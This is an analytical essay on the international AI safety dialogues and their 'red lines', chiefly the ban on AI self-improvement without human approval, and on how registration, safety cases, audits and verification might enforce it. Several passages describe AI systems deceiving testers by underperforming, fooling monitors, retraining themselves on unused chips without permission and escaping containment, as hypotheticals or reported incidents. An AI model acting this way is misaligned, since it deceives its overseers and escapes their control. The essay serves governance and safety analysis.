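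The published Ditchley statement is unlikely to have changed the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments were about to sign, though participants could have spoken to officials earlier in October. One of the scientists' requests resembled an order that the White House issued in the days before the summit, which required certain companies to disclose training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that one of its recent articles had recommended such disclosure, so the idea was already circulating in Washington. President Donald Trump later rescinded the order.

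Bengio is a clearer connection between Ditchley and Bletchley. The UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and that Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. He was an obvious choice with or without Ditchley. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the convenors of the dialogues, has claimed a larger influence for them. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, he says that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, but he does not name a policy.

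On the summit's second day, ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind recognised the importance of working together on safety testing. This came closer to the scientists' demand that developers prove their systems safe. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, which include neither China nor any Chinese company.

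## The Beijing statement of March 2024

Five months after the Ditchley meeting, the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the second meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists discussed research agendas and possible regulation on the first day and ended it with a joint statement. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI.

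The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI, which names neither them nor their ministries. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. A reader commenting on Slashdot's discussion of the article thought it meant only that Beijing was watching. The reader's view fits the evidence better. Enthusiasm in a closed meeting is not a commitment, and AI Safety in China noted that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, announced no new position in a speech on AI governance two weeks later. Still, the government let its officials discuss existential risk with foreigners, so it evidently did not regard the subject as off limits.

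AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, while IDAIS's own list has 25. Twelve of them had also signed at Ditchley. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua; and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had led the Chinese side of the Brookings talks. Thirteen of the 25 were based in China, compared with four of those who signed at Ditchley.

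Two signatories worked for large Chinese developers: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. According to AI Safety in China, neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, and their signatures did not commit the two companies to any concrete safety measure. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed, so the people who approve training runs at the leading American companies had no part in a text about human approval. In Geneva, by contrast, Western developers had attended and the largest Chinese ones had stayed away.

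### The five red lines

The signatories described their list as non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings. It has five entries:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
- **Power seeking.** It must not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** It must not make people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
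- **Cyberattacks.** It must not be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The entry on deception supports the one on self-improvement. Suppose a model deliberately does badly on tests of AI research skill. An engineer who trusts the results may let it work on its successor with little supervision, believing it could not do much alone. The engineer has explicitly approved the work, but based on false information.

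### What "able to" forbids

The red line on self-improvement forbids an ability, whereas the one on power seeking forbids actions. FAR.AI likewise describes the self-improvement line as a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve autonomously. A developer could therefore cross it by training a model that has this ability, perhaps before anyone knew that it did.

The wording is odd, however, because an ability does not usually depend on permission. Someone who can drive with a licence can also drive without one. The wording has two possible readings, which lead to different rules.

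One reading is that "able to" refers to skill. A model crosses the line if it could do all the work of making its successor, given the chips and data. Developers would then have to keep their models from becoming that good at AI research, or at least make sure the models could not do some essential step. On this reading the word "approval" adds nothing, since granting or withholding permission does not change a model's skill.

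The other reading is that "able to" refers to the model's situation. Suppose the same highly skilled model runs in a closed environment, and a person has to unlock the chips before each training run. The model knows how to make a successor but cannot do so until someone unlocks the chips. The word "approval" matters on this reading because it refers to that unlocking. Developers could build models as skilled as they liked, provided that the locks held. They would find this rule much easier to accept, but it is riskier for everyone else because containment can fail, as it did in summer 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment.

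The signatories did not choose between the two. Some later versions of the idea avoid the problem by going back to rules about conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025), which mentions the Beijing statement as a similar concept, gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to forbid. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it takes effect only once a system has begun to copy itself.

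### "Copy or improve itself"

Copying a model means putting its weights on another machine and running them there. This takes access, storage and chips but no research ability, so a fairly modest system might manage it if its owners were careless. Improvement is harder. It may mean training new weights or writing better code around the same weights, as in the AIDE² experiment, where an agent rewrote its own program. The phrase covers both and sets no minimum, so read literally it would include an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and makes fewer of them the next day. A regulation based on the phrase would have to specify how much improvement counts.

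A model that trains a separate, better model has not, strictly speaking, improved itself, because its own weights have not changed. The signatories covered this case in a second sentence, which extends the red line to exact copies and to "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The comparison is presumably with the system that creates them, but the signatories did not say which abilities to compare or how to measure them.

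### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

Approval has to be explicit, so a lack of objections is not enough. It also has to be human, so one AI system cannot approve the work of another. But it does not have to be given separately for each training run, because a written policy that permits a whole class of runs in advance is as explicit as a signature on each one.

The signatories put no condition on who the human is. On the wording alone, a company employee of any rank would qualify, as would a thief who stole a model's weights and told the model to copy itself onto his server, or anyone who downloaded a model with published weights. This gap is awkward for a group that included supporters of open-source AI. Zhang HongJiang and Xue both spoke in favour of open-source AI later that month, although Zhang also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification.

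Bengio told the Financial Times that governments should impose the red lines on the development and deployment of AI. Governments would then be responsible for enforcing the rule, but would not necessarily approve each act of self-improvement. A law with the same wording as the Beijing sentence could let an engineer give that approval.

On its natural reading, the Beijing sentence requires both human approval and human assistance, just as a rule that nobody may enter without a ticket and a passport requires both. A system therefore crosses the line if it can do without even one of them. On this reading, even a formal government licence could not make it acceptable for AI to produce its successor entirely by itself, because no human would be assisting. It is doubtful whether all the signatories meant to rule that out. On a looser reading, a system crosses the line only if it can do without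 both. Approval alone would then be sufficient, and "assistance" would add little.

Assistance also needs a lower limit. People build the chips and pay for the electricity, and if that counts as assistance, no system will ever cross the red line. The term is useful only if it means doing part of the work that the system could not have done itself. The heading supports this reading because it refers to "autonomous" replication or improvement.

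### The Chinese version

The Chinese text of the Ditchley statement was firmer than the English on the need for a regulator's approval. The visible differences between the two versions of the Beijing statement are milder. The English title is *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, while AI Safety in China translates the Chinese title as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which doesn't mention red lines. A Chinese official who saw only the title might not guess that the statement contained prohibitions.

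The sentence about the Cold War also differs. In the English version, "coordination" helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe, while in the Chinese version *hezuo* (cooperation) did. The Chinese text from Ditchley had used *xietiao*, which is closer to coordination. Coordination suggests that each side adjusts its conduct to match the other's, which is what the signatories wanted red lines to achieve. Cooperation can mean that or something much vaguer. Neither difference affects what a developer would have to do.

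Xue's later remarks help show how a well-connected Chinese signatory understood the idea. In an interview published on 19 March by *China Newsweek*, a magazine run by the state-owned China News Service, he spoke of "bottom lines" on safety. He thought countries could agree on these because they had an obvious common interest in keeping control of AI, while each could deal with the ordinary risks of AI in society by itself. He compared such an agreement to the global rules on civil aviation safety.

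### Five cases

The wording is easier to judge when applied to particular situations. The examples below assume that it requires both approval and assistance, and that assistance means doing a real share of the work.

If a model writes the code for a training run, and an engineer reads it, corrects some errors and starts the run, this does not cross the line, even if the new model is much better than the old one. The word "assistance" decides the case, because the engineer has done some of the work as well as approving the run. Whether the model could have managed without the engineer is a separate question that only a test could settle. The verdict also depends on the engineer actually reviewing the code. An engineer who glances at ten thousand lines and starts the run has still given explicit approval, but has hardly assisted.

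*AI agents run a whole training project after one budget sign-off.* A manager approves the money. The agents then choose the data, run the experiments, and train and test a new model that is as capable as they are. This crosses the line, and the deciding word is again "assistance", because no person did any of the research or engineering. The company could argue that money and chips are a form of assistance, or that on the looser reading of "and" the manager's approval is enough. Of the five cases, this is the closest to full automation of AI research, so it is unfortunate that the text leaves so much room for argument here.

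*A company gives standing approval.* A written policy allows a model to be retrained whenever its test scores fall, and the model itself starts the process. The policy counts as "explicit" approval, even though whoever signed it may know nothing about a particular run. The line is crossed only if engineers no longer take part in each run, because the sentence also requires human assistance. A requirement of "specific" approval would have ruled the policy out. Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, address the same weakness by pairing red lines for AI with red lines for people. One of the red lines for people is not to give up "meaningful and sufficient human control", which a company could do while complying with the Beijing sentence.

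*An agent retrains itself without being asked.* An agent told to fix a bug in a program finds unused chips and uses them to retrain itself on records of its own work. This crosses the line because the agent did not have human "approval". An engineer who later discovers the run and likes the result cannot change that, because the agent has already shown that it can act without permission. If the retraining fails and leaves the agent slightly worse, it has not improved itself, but it has probably still crossed the line by creating a system of "similar" ability.

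*A model trains a weaker one.* Without human help, a large model produces a small one that can run on a phone. This does not cross the line, because the new system's abilities are not "similar or greater". But a small model may know far less history and law than a large one and still be just as good at writing training code. Since the danger is AI that builds better AI, skill at AI research ought to count for most, but the signatories did not say so. The rule also does not prevent a strong system from emerging in two steps. If a model trains another that is 80% as able by some measure, and the second then improves itself by 30%, the result is 4% more able than the original, though only the second step crosses the line.

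### Registration, audits and access to markets

The signatories wanted governments to start by registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but they gave no figures. A developer knows roughly how much computing a run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can alert officials in time. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. A compute threshold would catch a big new successor model, but it could miss some forms of self-improvement that the red line covers and that need little computing, such as a short retraining or an agent's changes to its own code.

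Registration was meant to show governments what the most advanced AI within their borders could do, and to give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Those levers apply to models that already exist. The signatories also wanted to prevent the development of systems that breach the red lines, but they did not ask for a licence before training, the most direct way to prevent it.

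Chinese lawyers were debating the same choice. Five days after the meeting, a group led by Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft of a national AI law. According to AI Safety in China, it would require registration and yearly safety tests for "critical AI systems", including foundation models above some unspecified size. China already licensed some AI systems, and an earlier draft by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had listed risky applications that would need official approval in advance. The new draft had no such list, and it exempted free, open-source models.

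National regulators would next adopt "globally aligned requirements" for preventing breaches of the red lines. International auditors would then decide whether each country's regulations met the global standard, leaving the country's own regulator to examine the models. Access to world markets would depend on the result of the audit.

Suppose one country requires no safety evidence before its developers let AI agents train new models. Auditors find that its rules fall short, and other countries stop buying its companies' AI products. The lost sales give those companies a reason to ask their government for stricter rules. Aviation already works somewhat like this, so Xue's comparison is apt. National authorities certify aircraft and airlines, an international organisation audits the authorities, and some governments restrict airlines from countries whose supervision they consider inadequate.

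The comparison also shows where the plan is weak. An airline has to land abroad to do international business, but an AI company can train a successor model and use it only in its own offices. Losing foreign customers would not stop that, and the company or its government might accept the loss if the new model gave it a large lead. The United States and China both have big home markets, and countries that excluded either would have to give up some of the best AI available. The threat would probably work better on smaller countries, which need the world market, than on the two whose developers matter most.

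The signatories did not name the auditing body or say how it would reach decisions, or whether a country could block a finding against itself. They did call for multilateral institutions that would have "enforcement mechanisms" and ensure that the benefits of advanced AI were widely shared. That promise gives countries without leading developers something in return for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

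### The burden of proof

Under the plan, developers must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Ditchley statement required them to satisfy regulators, but the Beijing signatories did not specify whom developers must convince, though the rest of the plan suggests the national regulator. Acceptable evidence includes rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. Tests can show that a model is able to do something, but when the model fails, it may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. A quantitative guarantee would put a limit on the probability of a breach, and a proof would rule one out under stated assumptions.

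This could be the strictest part of the statement. In DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), Bengio says that scientists do not know how to ensure that future AI systems with general abilities are safe. If he is right, no developer could meet the burden for a system that came near the line, and a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to refuse every such system until the science improved. The signatories wanted methods for testing the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. They also repeated the Ditchley demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, although one signatory, Zhang HongJiang, suggested at least 10 or 15% later that month.

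### Why the plan gives no state a veto abroad

Suppose an American company wants its AI agents to train a successor model. It registers the run with an American authority and submits its evidence. The authority applies American rules, which auditors have compared with the global standard. No Chinese official receives the application or can refuse it. China can influence the outcome earlier, by helping to negotiate the standard, and later, by closing its market if the audit goes badly. American officials would be in the same position with a run in China.

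Approval therefore stays with national regulators, under outside inspection, and the signatories did not propose a joint veto. The multilateral institutions they proposed might later acquire that power, but states would have to grant it in a separate agreement. The signatories also did not explain how auditors would find out that a regulator was failing to apply its own rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, takes up this problem by calling for research into independent verification.

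### Early objections and replies

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the statement, reported "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). DailyAI noted absences, in particular that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". The organisers had gathered people who were willing to discuss extreme risks, so their agreement is poor evidence of what AI scientists in general believed, though it is better evidence that nationality did not divide those who took the danger seriously.

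Eugene van der Watt, who wrote the DailyAI article, also asked how long it would be before a coding tool such as Devin could replicate or improve itself. This is only partly fair as an objection to the wording, since a tool that writes code for an engineer has human approval and assistance. But it does show that a red line based on an ability will eventually block ordinary commercial progress, and that developers will then want to interpret it narrowly. Judging whether any system has since crossed the line requires tests that nobody had agreed on in March 2024.

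A related objection is that human approval may achieve very little. If a company's staff approve whatever their AI proposes, research goes almost as fast as it would without them, and people get little extra time to notice a fault. The requirement of human assistance partly answers this objection, because it keeps people involved in the work and somewhat limits its speed. To enforce it, though, a regulator would need to measure how much of a laboratory's research AI does by itself and decide how much is too much. Even a well-chosen limit might only delay the arrival of systems that people cannot control.

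Van der Watt also doubted that anyone could tell whether a model was hiding an intention to cross a line. The signatories had anticipated this with their entry on deception, but forbidding a model to mislead its testers does not help them catch it. Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps somewhat more, because if testers cannot tell whether a model is deceiving them, the developer has not convincingly demonstrated that it will stay within the lines, and the regulator has grounds to refuse approval.

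Some Slashdot readers thought governments would ignore the scientists because whichever side held back would lose the race. That is a serious objection to any limit that only one side accepts, and the signatories proposed red lines as a way to coordinate for that reason. Their answer works only if each side can check on the other. Another reader argued that Cold War treaties succeeded because other countries could detect a secret nuclear test, whereas the use of AI can't be detected in a comparable way, apart from hints such as hardware and power consumption. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who campaigned for a later international call for red lines, answered a similar doubt by proposing a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect AI companies. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more than they could from satellite images, including which training runs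 are under way and who started them. To apply the Beijing sentence, they would also have to find out what a model could do without human help.

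## Venice 2024 and Shanghai 2025: who would enforce the red lines

The Beijing signatories had listed what AI must not be able to do but had not settled how to enforce those limits. They took up that problem in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes three days of work on mechanisms to enforce the Beijing red lines. The Berggruen Institute, which also helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, co-hosted the meeting. A group of policymakers joined on the second day.

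About thirty people signed the result. According to IDAIS, they included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory from a leading American developer. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI, also signed. These three might one day have to write such rules or follow them. As in Beijing, everyone signed in a personal capacity.

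### Preparing for emergencies

The Venice scheme would start with each state giving a national authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would together write a global contingency plan. If a model copied itself from a data centre in one country to rented servers in another, officials in the first country would know how to recognise the model, but only officials in the second could order the servers shut down. With a plan, officials in the first country would already know whom to call and what to ask for.

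An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories wanted states to agree on these "regardless of their development timescale", so a government that expected dangerous AI in thirty years could agree to the same measures as one that expected it in three. They did not specify what a state would have to do once a model set off a tripwire, and governments would probably disagree most about that. The closest thing to such a body at the time was the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union, but not China, had agreed to form in Seoul that May.

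The signatories also asked states to "carve out" AI safety as a field for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This separation is hard to maintain for self-improvement, because an official judging whether a model could train its own successor has to know how good the model is at AI research, and a rival government would want the same information.

### Early-warning thresholds and safety cases

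By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a red line on ability, the model already exists and somebody could steal or misuse it. The Venice group therefore proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but once a model passes one, its developer has to provide much stronger evidence that it is safe.

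The signatories presented this as a way to harmonise some developers' existing voluntary policies. Chinese researchers had similar ideas. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, had suggested yellow warning lines as well as red ones, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China.

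*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the same approach, plots a system's capability against its safety. Ideally the two improve at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees. The five Beijing red lines lie in the region where capability is high and safety is low. Under this approach, a very capable model can be acceptable if its safety has kept up. The Beijing sentence on self-improvement, read literally, forbids an ability regardless of how safe the system is. The Venice scheme is closer to the 45-degree approach, because a developer may continue past an early-warning threshold if its evidence is good enough.

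The signatories gave no figures, and the right level for a threshold depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the red line is a score of 100 on some test of AI research, the best scores double every six months, and a safety review takes four months. The threshold can then be no higher than about 63, because a developer whose model scores 63 will have one that scores 100 four months later. If AI speeds up research so that scores double every three months, the same threshold gives only two months' warning, and the review finishes too late. A regulator could use past progress to choose a threshold for most red lines, but it is a poorer guide for self-improvement because the test measures the ability that makes progress faster.

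Above the threshold, the developer must submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The signatories noted that other safety-critical engineering fields commonly require one. They did not think tests were enough, because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

Two published versions of the Venice text set different standards for the safety case. In the version held by AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, IDAIS calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Noema's version requires developers to show, in a transparent and explainable way, that their design achieves a low probability of harm. Noema's wording would be easier to apply because a regulator can decide what counts as a low probability, while the scientific community has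 no procedure for deciding whether it is convinced.

### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a model and registered it with a Chinese safety authority. The authority's early-warning threshold is completing 50% of a set of AI research tasks without help, and the model completes 55%. The company wants to let the model do most of the work on its successor.

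The company now has to write its safety case. It could argue that the model still lacks some skill it would need to make a successor alone. That may be true of a model that fails 45% of the tasks, but it is hard to prove and may not be true of the next version. Or it could argue that the model is securely confined, because engineers control access to the chips and a program monitors for attempts to bypass those controls. Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance that the model will try to start an unauthorised training run within a year, a 2% chance that the access controls will fail to stop it, and a 5% chance that the monitor will miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 10,000.

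That calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. A model that can get past the access controls is probably also good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such attempts instead of 5%, the risk rises to one in 1,000. A developer and a regulator would argue largely about numbers like these, for which nobody has good data.

Independent auditors would then check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. The signatories also wanted the safety case for any sufficiently advanced system to cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Engineers might have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors do.

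The Chinese authority decides. For models past the threshold, the signatories added that states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. This optional measure is the closest the Venice text comes to a licence for self-improvement.

It also has a gap. "Further training" clearly covers more work on the same model, but the company wants to use that model to train a new one. The company could claim that this is neither further training of the old model nor deployment, if deployment means release to customers. To close the gap, a government would have to count a company's own use of a model for research as deployment. The signatories did want developers to show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross the red lines, so a strict regulator could also demand evidence about the new model. But they did not specify that developers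 must provide this evidence before they start training it.

If the authority approves, supervision continues. The signatories suggested automatic checks on whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and a safe shutdown if someone runs the model outside the conditions the case covers. For instance, if the case assumed that the model had no internet connection, connecting it would be a reason to shut the model down.

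### Where another state could object

The American government has no more say in this decision than it would have had under the Beijing plan. It could help write the international standards and complain afterwards, through the international body, that Chinese supervision is too lax. The signatories suggested that the body might in time use verification methods to enforce national frameworks, and that states could add penalties such as restricted market access. Those penalties would come too late to stop a particular training run.

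The United States could object to this one model through the mutual recognition arrangements, under which states would accept each other's safety assurances. If American officials thought the Chinese review inadequate, they could refuse to recognise it and keep the model out of the American market. But as with the Beijing market penalty, the company could still use the model at home to train its successor.

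In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. Such a regime would need some power to refuse a training run, so shared approval authority would fit here. The signatories did not say who would sit on the body holding that authority, how it would vote, or whether the country where the training takes place could overrule it.

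### Research on verification

Other states can play even a limited role only if they can check each other's claims. An American official who read the Shanghai company's safety case could not reliably tell whether the test results were genuine. The signatories proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to develop better methods, with money from many governments and philanthropists so that the research would be independent. The funds would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development in the AGORA version, and to a third in Noema's, the same share that the scientists had demanded for safety at Ditchley and in Beijing.

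The new methods would first let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards described in its safety case were in place. Later they might let states check each other, including their declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned outside audits, logging software, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted the methods to preserve privacy, since no company or government would hand its best model to a rival's inspectors. For example, a chip might produce a tamper-proof record of how long a job ran, which inspectors could compare with the declared run without seeing the model's weights.

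Such a record could expose an undeclared run, but it would not show whether a person or a model had designed it, and the Beijing sentence depends on that. Inspectors would also need the company's internal records or interviews with its engineers.

Outsiders can already learn something by testing models themselves. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a report, published the same month, in which Britain's AI Security Institute described 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The actions occurred in controlled tests of hacking ability and caused no known harm. Dong works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, so interest in independent evidence extends to the Chinese side.

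### Shanghai and the turn to behaviour

The Safe AI Forum held the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. Those who signed the meeting's statement pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems already deceive people and undermine efforts to control these systems. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed, notes that earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the future.

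Deception also undermines the Venice thresholds. If a model had deliberately scored 45% instead of 55%, the imaginary Shanghai company would not have had to write a safety case.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's record of the meetings, summarises the Shanghai statement as calling for:

- safety assurance from developers, with rigorous evaluations, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and monitoring both before and after deployment;
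- "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification;
- systems that are safe by design, meaning that developers build safety in from the start instead of adding it later.

NetEase, a Chinese news site, adds that developers would have to submit to third-party assessment, disclose risks and be able to switch a model off at any time, and that the international body would be permanent.

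None of these accounts mentions self-improvement among the demands. The red lines apply to actions, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral", so the emphasis had moved from what a system can do to what it does. Gu (2025) wrote on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the Beijing text had called for restraints on how the industry develops and uses AI, while the Shanghai text was about aligning and controlling the systems themselves.

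A red line on actions would still allow the company in the example to train a model capable of building a successor. Inspectors could check the company's records for violations, since actions are harder for a model to hide there than skills. But to show beforehand that a model will never take a given action, a developer has to predict its behavior in untested situations, and a deceptive model may behave well only while someone is watching. The signatories wrote of systems' "capability and propensity" to undermine control, which suggests that they still considered ability important.

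Self-improvement did come up elsewhere in Shanghai that week. The World AI Conference opened on 26 July, the day after the dialogue ended. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned there that AI would develop faster once it was in charge of its own training, and could go beyond what people can predict or control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on such risks. His speech may show better than the consensus statement does that the worry had reached people close to the Chinese leadership, although he could have talked about something else at the briefing.

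The Shanghai signatories also had somewhat closer links to Chinese policymaking. They included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the government and helps set technical standards. Bowman signed again, as did Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Participants presented the text to senior officials and company executives.

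At the conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Its announced goals were cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. They did not include verifying red lines, so it was not the body the scientists had asked for, though governments might one day give it that job.

### The three designs compared

The Venice statement has the most developed procedure of the three, but its wording on self-improvement comes from the Beijing statement. FAR.AI's summary of the Shanghai statement mentions neither an approving authority nor a penalty.

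| | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-improvement** | Red line on being able to do it without human approval and assistance | Beijing red line, by reference | Not mentioned in the summary |
| **Who approves** | An unspecified human; developers must also prove safety, apparently to the national regulator | The national authority; states could also require approval by independent experts | Not mentioned in the summary |
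| **Who verifies** | National regulators check models; international auditors check national rules | Independent auditors check developers; an international body may later check national systems | Third parties assess models; an international body coordinates verification |
| **Penalty** | Loss of access to world markets | Penalties such as conditional market access | Not mentioned in the summary |

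### Objections and the scientists' answers

One objection is that developers cannot do what the scientists ask. The Venice signatories admitted that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI, so requiring a safety case, like the Beijing burden of proof, could amount to a ban. In response, the group proposes funding that science and designing systems whose safety is easier to demonstrate.

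The Shanghai AI Laboratory has made a modest start on such systems. One of its projects checks code written by AI agents using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This could help when a model writes the software for a training run, but it would not prove that the resulting model is safe, because nobody can yet write a specification for safe behaviour in general.

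Another objection is that developers have not reliably kept the kind of voluntary promises the Venice signatories hoped to build on. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen developers had promised to publish safety frameworks. Compliance has been patchy worldwide, and none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled its commitments when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The scientists answer that states should make testing and audits compulsory.

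Compulsory rules need an authority that can enforce them. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to foreign safety institutes. AI Frontiers describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", without the means to do much research or evaluation of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more hopeful, and considers the association a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks and a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Both assessments may be right. The association is not one of the Chinese regulators that can refuse a licence, and it would need new powers to judge a safety case.

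*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) raises a different problem: lists of forbidden behaviour are always incomplete, because regulators add each new kind of harm only after discovering it. The paper proposes looking instead for the patterns of reasoning that lead a model to dangerous behaviour. The objection applies more to red lines on actions than to the Beijing sentence. A list of forbidden ways to self-improve might include retraining, rewriting one's own code and copying one's weights, but a capable model could still find another way, such as persuading an engineer to do the work. A limit on ability covers methods that nobody has thought of. A safety case also helps, because the developer has to argue that the whole design is safe rather than just go through a list.

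The early-warning thresholds have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that definitions of thresholds for intolerable risk are still largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. If a threshold is only a phrase such as "close to crossing a red line", Chinese and American authorities could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The international body would then struggle to tell a lax regulator from one that had interpreted the phrase differently.

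The Venice signatories acknowledged that scientists would first have to agree more fully on the risks and red lines. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including self-replication and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". For an accompanying technical report, researchers tested 18 advanced models against these red lines and indicators.

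## Whether the self-improvement line can be tested, and whether it has been crossed

The Venice group wanted early-warning thresholds but gave no figures, so nobody could yet tell whether a model had crossed the Beijing line on self-improvement. People close to the dialogues soon tried to make the line measurable. The Safe AI Forum held a two-day workshop for 20 experts, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) set out what they agreed. Four of the paper's 13 authors worked for the Forum, including both co-founders, and five worked at Fudan University, Tsinghua University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

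They concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The meaning of the Beijing line also shifts between their paraphrases. In one, no AI system should be "able" to improve itself without approval, and in the other, none should be "allowed" to. A developer's rule for its staff and agents could satisfy the second version but not the first.

### Two thresholds and four measures

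A developer reaches Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. For example, if a company would lose 30% of this productivity by laying off half of these staff and 35% by giving up its agents, it has crossed the threshold.

Because the comparison concerns real work, a model can't hide its ability just by failing a test. But a company won't dismiss half its researchers to make the comparison, so it has to estimate both losses. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code the agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take a researcher weeks, and how useful technical staff find them.

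Two safeguards should be in place by then. First, people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, and they should not let AI judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. Second, the company should be able to detect AI agents seriously misusing its chips, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run, even if the agents try to defeat the monitoring. These safeguards fill in some of what the Beijing sentence left out. For example, if an engineer starts a run without understanding the code, the run has human approval, but the company would not meet the first safeguard.

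Threshold Two concerns speed. A developer reaches it when AI agents can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities under three conditions:

- they can do it quickly, for example within a year;
- they need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training;
- they need no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

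"Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The limit on computing power is generous, since a project could use 50 times as much as a leading developer uses for training and still qualify. The limit on human help is more useful, because it sets a minimum for what counts as "assistance", which the Beijing sentence did not. A system would still cross the threshold if it needed a few technicians to replace broken chips, but not if it needed a team of expert researchers.

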